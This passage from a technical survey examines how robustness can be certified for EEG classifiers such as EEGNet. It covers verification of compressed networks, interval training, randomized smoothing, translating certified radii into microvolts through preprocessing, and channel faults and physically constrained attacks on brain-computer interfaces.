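If this bound is at least zero for every other class, the compressed network's margin is never smaller than the original's, so it classifies an input correctly whenever the original does. The bound comes from linear programs that use the same inequalities for ReLU and max-pooling as before.

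Both networks must receive the same perturbed segment in this calculation. Bounding them separately would allow different perturbations for the original and the compressed copy, the same error that occurs in interval analysis of the two identical filters. On MNIST at a budget of 0.01, analyzing the original and pruned networks together narrowed the computed range of margin differences by 84.2%. The average lower bound, in the direction from the pruned network to the original, rose from −3.14 to 1.06. For distilled networks, whose structure differs from the original's, the range narrowed by only 30.9%.

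Local implication is weaker than robustness because it can hold even when both networks miss the seizure. For example, a perturbation might push the original's margin for "seizure" down to −1 and the compressed network's margin down to −0.5. Implication transfers robustness only if the original is robust. If a verifier certifies the original's correct answer and proves the implication at the same perturbation budget, the compressed network is certified too. Implications also chain, so a developer could prove one from the original to a pruned network and another from the pruned network to its quantized version.

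On CHB-MIT, Baninajjar and colleagues tested compressed versions of the personal detectors at budgets of up to 0.002. A device maker needs proof that the compressed network is right wherever the original is. For pruned, quantized and distilled networks, the researchers could prove this less often than the reverse. For the verification-friendly networks, they could prove the two about equally often on average. The number of proofs generally fell as the budget grew, and the paper does not establish whether the margins deteriorated or the approximation became looser.

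These results don't establish that compression makes detectors less reliable, because the test is stricter than the definition. If compression only halved every score, the two networks would give identical answers on every input. But the compressed network's margins would be half as large, so the test would fail to prove that it is right wherever the original is, though it could prove that the original is right wherever the compressed network is. A change in the scale of the scores could therefore produce the same asymmetry as the CHB-MIT results.

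The paper's MNIST results show how strict the margin test is. At a budget of 0.001, ordinary verification certified 100% of the test images for each of three networks. Each network was therefore correct throughout every neighborhood, so each implied the other two on every image. Yet the margin test established only 0% to 57% of these implications, depending on the pair. Baninajjar and colleagues note that their method could check implication directly, by minimizing the second network's margin over only the inputs that the first classifies correctly. That check would be more useful for choosing a detector to install.

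### Training a network to be verifiable

*VNN* changes a network after training. A developer can also include the verifier in training, so that the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that even plain interval analysis can work well for this.

At each training step, interval analysis computes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. Together they form a worst-case score vector F_worst, which may be worse than anything the network can produce. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on this vector:

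κ · J(F(x), y) + (1 − κ) · J(F_worst, y).

The perturbation budget usually starts at zero and grows during training, because the network's output ranges are so wide at first that a large budget would keep it from learning anything useful. Unlike adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations, interval training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so success on a segment proves that no perturbation within the budget changes its classification.

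Training a network for certified robustness can greatly reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' network classified only about half of the test images correctly and was certified robust on just under a third. To keep the ranges of possible activations narrow, training has to keep the absolute values of the weights small, even where positive and negative weights would largely cancel. This may especially affect EEG classifiers, because a band-pass filter relies on such cancellation to suppress slow drifts, and the half-second filters in EEGNet have many weights.

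Adversarial training can also make networks easier to verify, even though it computes no bounds. Baninajjar and colleagues compared a normally trained MNIST network with two trained against PGD attacks. The table gives the share of images certified at three ℓ∞ perturbation limits.

| Training (MNIST image results) | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 89% | 17% |
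| Against PGD, budget 0.1 | 100% | 99% | 29% |
| Against PGD, budget 0.3 | 100% | 99% | 87% |

The networks differ little at 0.01 but greatly at 0.04. It would therefore make sense to run a verifier on the EEGNets that Chen and colleagues hardened with alignment and adversarial training, because their accuracy under attack is high enough that the verifier could certify many of their predictions.

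Training cannot remove every weakness of interval analysis. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that any network that classifies just three points has a consistent robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved the stronger result that interval analysis fails on some finite sets of well-separated points, whatever the weights are.

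An earlier theorem by the same three researchers shows that any continuous function can be closely approximated by some ReLU network for which interval analysis gives almost exact ranges. The two results are compatible because the earlier theorem allows a small error and lets the network be chosen to suit the function, whereas in the three-point theorem the network is given and the requirement is chosen to expose its weakness. Neither theorem predicts how many EEG segments could be certified for a trained network, and the existence of a suitable network does not mean that training will find it.

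The triangle relaxation also has limits, even for simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, the relaxation is inexact on some box of inputs. To overcome this limit, a verifier must consider several neurons jointly or split the problem into cases.

### Is EEGNet within reach?

The strongest general-purpose verifiers combine optimized linear bounds with case splitting and run on graphics processors. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural network verifiers several times in a row from 2021. These verifiers have verified image networks with millions of parameters, mostly at small perturbation budgets. EEGNet is far smaller, but the difficulty of verification depends more on the number of uncertain neurons, which varies with the budget and the training as well as the size of the network.

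The usual exact search does not work with EEGNet's ELU activation, but the activation can still be approximated with straight lines. The standard ELU is x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, so it is convex. Over any input range, the line joining the curve's two endpoints therefore lies on or above the curve, and every tangent lies on or below it.

For small perturbations, ELU is easier to enclose than ReLU. When the input ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the upper bounding line is up to 0.05 above the ReLU's graph but at most about 0.0027 above the ELU's. Halving a range centered on zero halves the error for ReLU but cuts it to roughly a quarter for ELU. A verifier can split a range into shorter pieces, as Shi and colleagues did for general nonlinear functions in 2024. If the true worst-case margin is positive, a finite number of pieces is enough in principle to prove it, though that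 number may be impractically large.

Using a full electrode set adds some computation but no ELU neurons, because EEGNet's spatial filters combine all the electrodes before the first ELU. The number of ELU neurons depends on the number of time steps and filters. A segment of 512 time steps has about 10,000 of them with either two or 22 channels, and four seconds of CHB-MIT would have about twice as many. Propagating lines through a network of this size is realistic on current hardware, but solving a separate linear program to tighten every neuron's range would be far slower. For comparison, Baninajjar and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per MNIST image on a laptop to compare pairs of networks with 1,400 neurons each.

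More electrodes widen the ranges, since an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every channel at once. EEGNet's usual training keeps the ℓ2 norm of each spatial filter's weights at or below 1. The sum of their absolute values can then be at most √2 (about 1.4) for two channels and √23 (about 4.8) for 23. At the same budget, the perturbation reaching an ELU can therefore be up to about 3.4 times as large with 23 channels as with two. A certificate for a two-channel wearable detector is thus weak evidence that the same architecture is robust on a full hospital recording.

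Better verification would not make an ordinary EEGNet robust. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, even an exact verifier with unlimited time could certify no more segments than survived Rehman and Shafique's attack. At budgets ten or a hundred times smaller, a verifier might certify many of the segments that Bindra's Lipschitz bound could not, because fewer segments have damaging perturbations and the lines fit the ELU more closely. Networks trained for robustness offer the best chance of useful certificates at larger budgets.

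## What could randomized smoothing certify for EEG?

Lipschitz bounds and formal verification analyze a network's weights and tend to get looser or slower as the network grows. Randomized smoothing only requires running the classifier on many noisy copies of a segment and counting the votes. The certificate applies to the majority vote, which may be less accurate than the original classifier.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a bound that holds for any classifier. It therefore covers CSP+LDA and FBCSP+LDA, whose log-variance features have no global Lipschitz constant, as well as pruned and 8-bit networks.

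### From a vote to a radius

Let f be the original classifier and ξ a noise vector whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that f is most likely to assign to x + ξ. Let p be the probability of that class, which is the share of votes it would win if the number of copies were unlimited. Then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with

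‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.841 and 2.5 for p = 0.994.

The proof asks how quickly the winning class could lose votes. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that give the class a share p before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the move is

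Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. A perturbation of size 0.25 could lower the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and the class would still win.

The result is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates. Later work showed that, for any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, so the designer can set this function's Lipschitz constant in advance by choosing σ. A larger σ makes the constant smaller but the noisy copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 using σ = 0.25, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For a radius of 1, they raised σ to 0.50, which lowered accuracy to 57% and certified 37%. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4% at that radius without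 using noisy copies.

The short formula assumes the worst about the other classes, namely that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. The general formula uses the runner-up's share p_B:

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The difference could matter for motor imagery, where classifiers are often unsure among four classes. If the classes get 45%, 20%, 20% and 15% of the votes, the general formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, but the standard procedure would abstain because no class has more than half.

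### Tight for the vote share, loose for the network

The certified radius is the largest that can be proved from σ and p alone. For any perturbation beyond it, there is a classifier with the same p whose majority vote changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the true radius equals the certified radius. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so the true radius of its majority vote can be larger, but determining whether it is requires more information than p.

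Cohen and colleagues tested how loose the certified radius was by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD. They changed the decision on 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% within twice the radius. So for at least 53% of these images, the certified radius was at least half the true robust radius. For the rest, either the bound was looser or the attack was too weak.

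The gap between robustness under attack and certified accuracy can be a poor measure of how loose a bound is. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and cites this as a sign that a bound based on 200 copies is conservative. However, the robustness figure leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The attack also used an ℓ∞ budget and perturbations computed on a different model, whereas the certificates are in ℓ2.

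*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothed image classifiers against black-box attacks. It found a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that stop the attacks while preserving accuracy. Tuning σ for the best certificates may therefore sacrifice accuracy that a defence against realistic attackers could keep.

### How many copies can a wearable device afford?

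For a neural network, p has to be estimated from a finite number of votes. The standard procedure uses a small batch, often 100 copies, to guess the leading class. It then draws a larger, fresh batch and computes a lower confidence bound on that class's share. If all m copies in the second batch agree, the bound is

p ≥ α^(1/m),

where α is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Even a classifier that never changes its answer gets only a limited radius. The table applies the formula with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence.

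| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies multiplies the computation by 100 but the radius by only about 1.5. The confidence level also applies to each certificate separately. A device that issues one every second makes 86,400 a day, and at 99.9% confidence up to 86 of them could be invalid on average. Lowering α to one in a million would reduce that average to fewer than one a day, and when the votes are unanimous it would take only twice as many copies to certify the same radius.

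Using 100,000 copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a desktop graphics card. EEGNet is far smaller than their networks, but a wearable device's processor is also far less powerful than a desktop graphics card. Classifying a segment with 22 channels and 512 time steps takes roughly 6 million multiplications, nearly all of them in the first layer. A chip that performs 100 million multiplications a second could therefore classify 16 copies in one second, enough to certify a radius of at most 0.10 at σ = 0.25.

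EEGNet's temporal and spatial filters are both linear, so a program can combine the electrode signals first and then filter the 16 results. This order greatly reduces the work, to under 0.8 million multiplications, and the same chip could then classify about 130 copies a second and certify a radius of up to 0.41. It would also have to generate almost 1.5 million random numbers.

A device could instead vote with few copies and leave certification to a server. On ImageNet, a vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate. The voting procedure abstains when the result is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote close to a tie while staying within the certified radius. The majority over infinitely many copies would not change, but the device would often give no answer, which could mean a missed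 alarm in a seizure detector.

### Certificates for other signals

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of time series. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) certified three types of network on six public data sets of sensor readings, recorded movements and simulated signals. Each series has one channel of 60 to 300 time steps, whereas a full motor imagery trial has 22,000 inputs.

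Their method aims to make the votes more consistent. During training, it sets random parts of each series to zero so the network learns to handle missing values. At test time, it applies five masks to every noisy copy and averages the network's outputs into one vote. The masks must stay the same for all inputs because the proof requires a fixed classifier. An ensemble of five separately trained networks serves the same purpose but takes about five times as long to train.

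Masking helped most on ChlorineConcentration, the data set most vulnerable to attack. At σ = 0.4, it raised the average certified radius of a convolutional network from 0.24 to 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the type of mask, while accuracy stayed close to 60%. Dong and colleagues' ℓ2 PGD attack, with a budget of 0.25, succeeded on 98% of inputs against an ordinary network, 55% against a smoothed one and about 25% against smoothed networks with masks. On the more robust CricketX data, masks gave little or no advantage over plain smoothing at larger budgets.

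The average radii call for caution on two data sets. On CBF, an easy simulated data set, the average radius at σ = 0.1 was 0.248, which is about the most that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify. The true radii may be much larger, but certifying them would require more noisy copies. On ChlorineConcentration, the convolutional network's average radius grew to 3.2 as σ rose to 1.6, while its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%. Networks of all three types ended up at nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that they gave the most common answer for almost every input. Such a classifier has large certified radii because noise rarely changes its answer, as with the program that always outputs "left hand".

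An ℓ2 radius is also poorly suited to signals that can arrive slightly early or late, because a short delay changes almost every sample. Belkhouja and Doppa combined smoothing with statistical features of the series, and Dong and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees do not use the standard ℓp norms. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detectors under dynamic time warping, a distance that allows parts of a signal to stretch or shift. Neither kind of guarantee converts directly into an ℓ2 radius.

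Speech is closer to EEG in the number of inputs. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, smoothed networks that turn a recording into a vector and match it to the nearest of 1,118 enrolled speakers. They averaged the vectors of the noisy copies instead of counting votes, so the method can be used for speakers who were not in the training data. Systems that identify people by their EEG could use it too.

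The radii were very small. With σ = 0.01, the certified accuracy curves cover ℓ2 radii of a few thousandths. Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second has 48,000 inputs, so a perturbation of 0.004 spread evenly changes each sample by about 0.00002, less than one step of 16-bit audio if the waveform runs from −1 to 1. Computation took about 30 seconds with one network and 120 seconds with the other. Accuracy under the attacks that Korzh and colleagues tried was well above certified accuracy, but they point out that stronger attacks exist and might narrow the gap.

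No smoothing certificate for EEG has come to light so far, though one may exist in the medical or engineering literature.

### What the noise results imply for EEGNet

Bindra's tests with Gaussian noise allow a rough calculation of what smoothing might achieve. This again assumes that the severity scale is the noise's standard deviation in standardized units. For each noise level, the table shows the vote share needed to certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and an upper limit on the certified accuracy.

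| Noise σ | Measured accuracy under noise | Share p needed for radius 0.25 | Calculated limit on certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.8% | 0.994 | 57.2% |
| 0.25 | 43.2% | 0.841 | 51.3% |
| 0.50 | 28.5% | 0.691 | 41.2% |

The limit follows because accuracy under noise is the average vote share of the correct class over all test segments. At σ = 0.25 this average is 43.2%. If every certified segment needs a share of at least 84.1%, then at most 43.2 / 84.1, or 51.3%, of the segments can reach that share. The lower limit is zero, because the average could be 43.2% even if every segment fell below 84.1%.

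Low noise preserves accuracy, but nearly all the noisy copies must then receive the same label. At σ = 0.10, 1,000 copies certify a radius of only 0.246 even if every label matches, and certifying 0.25 takes at least 1,109 copies. At σ = 0.25, about 880 matching labels out of 1,000 are enough to certify 0.25, but the network must stay accurate under noise whose ℓ2 norm is over 100 times that radius.

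These figures are not measured certificates, because Bindra reports averages rather than the vote shares of individual segments, and the calculation depends on the assumed noise scale. Bindra's networks were also not trained on noisy segments. Cohen and colleagues train the original classifier on noisy inputs with the same σ, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy on images drops sharply without such training. EEGNets trained on noisy segments might therefore do considerably better than Bindra's.

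A single graphics card could easily run this experiment. The nine subjects' second sessions contain 2,592 segments, so 10,000 copies of each would require about 26 million classifications by a very small network. The result would show whether smoothing can certify segments that the Lipschitz bound could not.

### More inputs, smaller changes at each one

The ℓ∞ budget that a given ℓ2 radius covers shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, even though the formula for the radius does not contain n. On a full motor imagery trial, √n is about 148, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.95 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.95 / 148, or 0.0064. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a broad class of distributions that draw the noise independently at each input, so switching to another distribution in that class would hardly help.

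An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.79 to rule out attacks like Rehman and Shafique's, which have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005. At σ = 0.25, certifying that radius would take more than 8,000 noisy copies of the input, all classified the same way. At σ = 0.50, about 120 would be enough, but noise of that size reduced the accuracy of Bindra's EEGNet to 28.5%, close to guessing.

Larger inputs can sometimes tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that a high-resolution image remains recognizable at a higher σ because neighboring pixels carry similar information and averaging them removes noise. The same should hold for an EEG signal sampled twice as fast, if the added frequencies contain nothing the classifier needs. The signal could then tolerate about √2 times as much noise, so the ℓ2 radius would grow by √2 and the ℓ∞ budget would stay the same instead of shrinking. Extra electrodes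 help in this way only to the extent that they record the same activity as their neighbors.

### Rounding errors and discarded copies

Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that floating-point rounding can make a smoothing certificate wrong even when the vote count is right. In one example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although a perturbation of size 0.8 changed the decision. The proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, so that a classifier cannot reliably tell which input a copy came from. After rounding, the last digits of a noisy copy x + ξ can reveal which input it came from.

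Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a classifier that exploits those digits, but someone who wants false certificates could build one. Voráček and Hein proposed a sound procedure for inputs on a fixed grid, such as 8-bit pixels. On the image classifiers they tested, it gave certificates similar to those from the usual procedure. Raw EEG also lies on a fixed grid because the amplifier stores integers, but standardizing it divides each segment by its own standard deviation, so the values no longer share a grid. A developer could restore one by rounding the standardized values to multiples of 1/65,536 before adding noise. For a segment with 11,264 inputs, this would reduce the certified radius by at most 0.0016.

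A more likely mistake in EEG software is to discard some of the noisy copies. Many pipelines reject segments with extreme amplitudes as artifacts, and a developer might apply the same rule to the copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, explain why this can invalidate the radius. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten copies and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "left hand". Then only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label. A perturbation can change which copies the filter keeps, and the usual formula does not account for this.

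Khilji and colleagues tested a published image classifier that keeps only the noisy copies on which the network is more than 90% confident. The usual formula, applied to the vote shares among the remaining copies, appeared to certify 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. In a selected group of 128 images, they found and verified 12 whose predicted class changed within the claimed radius. A valid method that counts the discarded copies in the total certified 32.0%. Smoothing without any filter certified 39.2%, so discarding the uncertain copies reduced the share of images that could be validly certified.

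The ordinary formula remains valid when a filter discards some copies if the set of accepted copies is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted copies is also accepted. A fixed limit on the amplitude of every sample produces a convex set, but a threshold on the network's confidence generally does not. Applying the same band-pass filter to every copy also keeps the formula valid, because it discards no copies and becomes part of the classifier.

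### Can certificates be made cheaper?

One approach is to stop drawing copies once the radius is known accurately enough. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such methods used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average on CIFAR-10 instead of 10,000, which is still far too many for a small device.

RRISE needs no noisy copies after deployment. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered input. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate calibration set and subtract a safety margin from every later prediction. On four image data sets, the share of images that were correctly classified and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained with 10,000 noisy copies. The method had saved as much computation as its preparation took after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. A device that decides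 once a second would reach that number in 14 to 28 hours.

The guarantee is much weaker, however. The main results allow a 25% chance that the estimated vote share is too high, compared with 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The guarantee also holds only if the new and calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. EEG recorded on another day may not meet that condition, and there is no reason to expect that a segment altered by an attacker would. Ordinary smoothing draws new votes for each segment, so its guarantee holds in both cases.

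Lin and colleagues approximate the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. They treat the network as linear near the input, calculate how the noise would spread the class scores, and draw samples from that simpler distribution. On two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. They justify the certificates theoretically, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. The linear approximation is most accurate for small noise, and at σ = 0.25 the noise on an EEG segment has about a quarter of the segment's norm. Unless someone bounds the approximation error for EEGNet, the radius would be an estimate, like a CLEVER score.

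## Does a bound on the classifier's input hold for the signal at the electrodes?

A certified radius applies to the segment that the classifier receives, usually in units of that segment's standard deviation. Disturbances at the electrodes are measured in microvolts, and the processing chain can shrink or enlarge them before they reach the classifier.

### A radius in microvolts

Suppose a method certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a full motor imagery trial of 22,000 inputs, and each channel has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts after filtering. A perturbation spread evenly over the trial can change each sample by 0.5 / √22,000, or 0.0034 standard deviations, which is about 0.03 microvolts. A perturbation confined to fewer samples can change each one by more.

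| Where the change falls | Samples | Largest even change |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 channels, four seconds | 22,000 | 0.03 µV |
| One channel, four seconds | 1,000 | 0.16 µV |
| All 22 channels, a tenth of a second | 550 | 0.21 µV |
| One channel, a tenth of a second | 25 | 1 µV |
| A single sample of one channel | 1 | 5 µV |

These amounts are small compared with the errors that even good equipment introduces. BBCI's Data set IVa stores voltages in steps of 0.1 microvolt. On a trial of this length, this rounding typically causes an error with an ℓ2 size of 0.43, nearly the whole radius. A good laboratory amplifier typically adds noise of a few tenths of a microvolt. At 0.3 microvolts, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 4.4, or about 2 after an 8–32 Hz band-pass filter like the one Chen and colleagues used.

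Amplifier noise does not invalidate the certificate, because the recorded segment already contains it. But if the same brain activity had been recorded with different amplifier noise, the filtered segment would have differed by about 2.8, and the certificate does not guarantee that the classifier would have given it the same class.

Portable headsets are noisier. Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh (2026) report in *E-MagDiP* that two consumer models had noise of up to 3.46 microvolts, about 100 times the change that the radius allows when it is spread evenly. An OpenBCI research board had 5.7 microvolts of noise with a notch filter against mains hum and 38.4 without it, but the board was set to its lowest gain, which is not a low-noise setting.

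Artifacts from blinks and muscle activity are even larger. A blink commonly reaches about 100 microvolts at electrodes near the eyes, and a tense jaw can add tens of microvolts. A smooth 100-microvolt bump lasting 0.3 seconds on one channel has an ℓ2 norm of about 61, more than 120 times the radius. A filter that starts at 8 Hz would remove most of this bump, but one that starts at 0.5 Hz would let most of it through.

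Covering a change of 1 microvolt at every sample would take an ℓ2 radius of about 15. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most 0.95, even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of the input the same label.

### Tracing a certificate back through the processing

Let u be the raw recording in microvolts and P(u) the prepared segment. If

‖P(u′) − P(u)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖u′ − u‖₂ for every u′,

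then a certified radius r at the classifier's input guarantees a radius of r / K for the raw recording. Khilji and colleagues state the same requirement for smoothing: if a learned map comes before the noise, a certificate for the original observation needs a verified bound on that map.

Fixed linear steps are the easiest to handle, because multiplying their spectral norms gives a valid K, as it does for the linear layers of a network. A filter's output also depends on earlier samples, so the budget for the raw signal must include any disturbance shortly before the segment begins.

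The choice of reference matters more than most filters do. Subtracting the average of all 22 channels from each channel never enlarges a change. Subtracting the signal of one separate electrode from all 22 can enlarge it by a factor of √23 (about 4.8), because a disturbance at that electrode appears in every channel. With the average of two earlobe electrodes, the factor is √12 (about 3.5).

| Step | Greatest enlargement of an ℓ2 change |
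|---|---|
| Filter with a peak gain of 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Subtracting the average of all channels | 1 |
| Subtracting one reference electrode from 22 channels | 4.8 |
| Dividing by a fixed 10 µV | 0.1 per µV |
| Standardizing a segment with a standard deviation of 10 µV | about 0.1 per µV for small changes |
| Standardizing a segment with a standard deviation of 2 µV | about 0.5 per µV for small changes |
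| Rejecting segments above a threshold | No finite limit |

Suppose a pipeline applies the filter, subtracts the average of all channels and divides by 10 microvolts. Then K is 1.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.11 per microvolt, and a radius of 0.5 at the classifier becomes 4.5 microvolts in the raw recording, or 0.03 microvolts per sample if spread evenly. If the pipeline subtracts a single reference electrode instead of the average, K is 0.53 per microvolt and the raw radius is 0.95 microvolts.

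The alignment step in ABAT, which multiplies each segment by R^(−1/2), is also linear once R is fixed. Alignment enlarges changes most in the directions where the EEG varies least. If two neighboring electrodes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, it enlarges a change in their difference about ten times as much as a change in their sum. A small fault at one of the two electrodes can therefore become a large change at the classifier's input.

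A single worst-case factor K also does not show how much the linear steps weaken a particular disturbance. A notch filter that weakens mains hum by a factor of 1,000 would reduce a 20-microvolt hum on all channels to an ℓ2 size of about 0.2 at the classifier. The certificate would cover this hum because 0.2 is well within the radius of 0.5, even though the hum is far outside the 4.5-microvolt raw radius. For a known disturbance, an engineer should therefore pass it through the linear steps and measure the output rather than divide the radius by K.

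### Steps that depend on the data

Standardizing each segment by its own standard deviation s has no global K, because s can be arbitrarily close to zero. For a particular segment, however, one can calculate the raw radius exactly. Standardization gives every segment the length √n, so only the direction of the signal matters once the mean is gone. Working out how far a raw change can turn that direction gives a raw radius of

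s · r · √(1 − r² / 4n),

which for small r is almost exactly s · r. A certificate of 0.5 is thus worth 5 microvolts on a segment with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, but only 1 microvolt on a quiet segment with a standard deviation of 2. The quietest recordings get the weakest guarantee in physical units.

Standardizing each channel separately makes this worse. If an electrode has almost lost contact and its signal varies by only 0.1 microvolts, the software amplifies that signal until it is as strong as the others. A change of 0.05 microvolts on that channel can then be as large as the entire certified radius.

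Artifact rejection can turn a tiny change in the signal into a different outcome. If the software discards any segment that exceeds 100 microvolts, and a segment peaks at 99.99, raising the peak sample by 0.02 microvolts causes the segment to be dropped, so no finite K exists. A certificate can still cover this step if the distance to the threshold is also checked. A segment that peaks at 80 microvolts, with a raw radius of 5, cannot exceed 85 under any covered change, so the software keeps it and the class stays the same. In general, the raw radius with rejection included is the smaller of the classifier's raw radius and the distance from the peak to the threshold. Other steps that involve a choice, such as replacing a bad channel or deleting a component that resembles a blink, need a similar check.

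### Why size is a poor measure of danger

Research on images usually limits an attacker to small changes because a person would notice large ones, but this reason is weaker for EEG. A neurologist reading a seizure recording might notice a strange waveform, but someone typing with an EEG speller sees only the letters. An attacker who expects nobody to inspect the signal has little reason to stay within any certified radius.

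*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) presents attacks that filter the EEG and reports that they worked on three data sets from different kinds of BCI. The change a filter makes is proportional to the signal. A filter that removes a tenth of the power of a standardized motor imagery trial changes it by about 47 in ℓ2 norm, although the result may look like ordinary EEG.

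Ordinary faults can be just as large. In standardized units, silencing one channel for a whole trial changes the input by √1,000, or about 32, and swapping two neighboring channels with a correlation of 0.9 changes it by 20. Both changes are far outside any radius discussed so far.

Conversely, a large change can be harmless. Kalupahana and colleagues used radio signals to add noise to EEG to protect the wearers' privacy. Across ten people, average noise rose from 21.5 to 28.8 microvolts, and they report minimal impact on the accuracy of an SSVEP classifier. If the added noise was independent of the existing noise, its standard deviation was about 19 microvolts, hundreds of times the even change in the first table.

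### Missing and mislabelled channels

Wang and Li, in *What Robustness Evaluation Is Needed Toward Practical Usage of EEG Decoding Models?*, measured the effect of such faults on four networks, using data from BCI Competition IV 2a. They pooled all subjects and sessions and randomly split the trials into training and test sets. During testing, they either set randomly chosen channels to zero or shuffled the order of the channels, using either the same order for every trial or a new order for each one. The table shows mean accuracy; chance is 25%.

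| Network | Intact | 10% lost | 30% lost | 50% lost | Same shuffle | New shuffle each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep4Net | 61.4% | 45.5% | 33.9% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| EEGConformer | 60.5% | 42.8% | 31.6% | 29.0% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| EEGNet | 59.1% | 42.1% | 32.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| ShallowFBCSPNet | 60.0% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 27.7% |

EEGNet fell 17 percentage points when it lost about two of the 22 channels, close to the drop of more than 15 points that Bindra found at the lowest severity. EEGConformer, which uses attention, did no better than the convolutional networks.

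Wang and Li describe accuracy above 29% with half the channels missing as reasonable performance, which is generous because EEGNet's advantage over guessing shrank from 34 points to 4.5. Shuffling all the channels left accuracy only one to three points lower than removing half of them, which is weak support for their conclusion that the networks are much more sensitive to the order of channels than to missing ones. A complete shuffle is also a far more drastic fault than losing two electrodes. Swapping just two channels would be a fairer comparison and is a more likely mistake in a clinic.

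### Attacks that obey physical constraints

An attacker without access to the software faces limits that a norm does not express. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) compares attacks on EEG systems by four of them:

- Trial-specificity: the attacker needs a different perturbation for each trial.
- Channel-specificity: each channel needs its own waveform.
- Causality: the attacker must see the whole trial before computing a perturbation that should already have begun.
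- Synchronization: the attacker must know when the trial starts.

The gradient attacks that started this field have these problems, which is one reason they are hard to carry out on a working device. Attacks with simpler waveforms avoid some of the problems. The review describes one that uses a square wave against SSVEP spellers. A square wave contains a strong sine wave at its own frequency, plus weaker ones at odd multiples, so it can imitate the response to a character flickering at that frequency. Common SSVEP decoders compare the EEG with both sine and cosine waves, so the attack's exact start time matters less.

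The review also describes a train of narrow pulses that meets all four constraints and that an attacker can add during recording. The review calls it the most practical attack known at the time, but it also requires altered training data.

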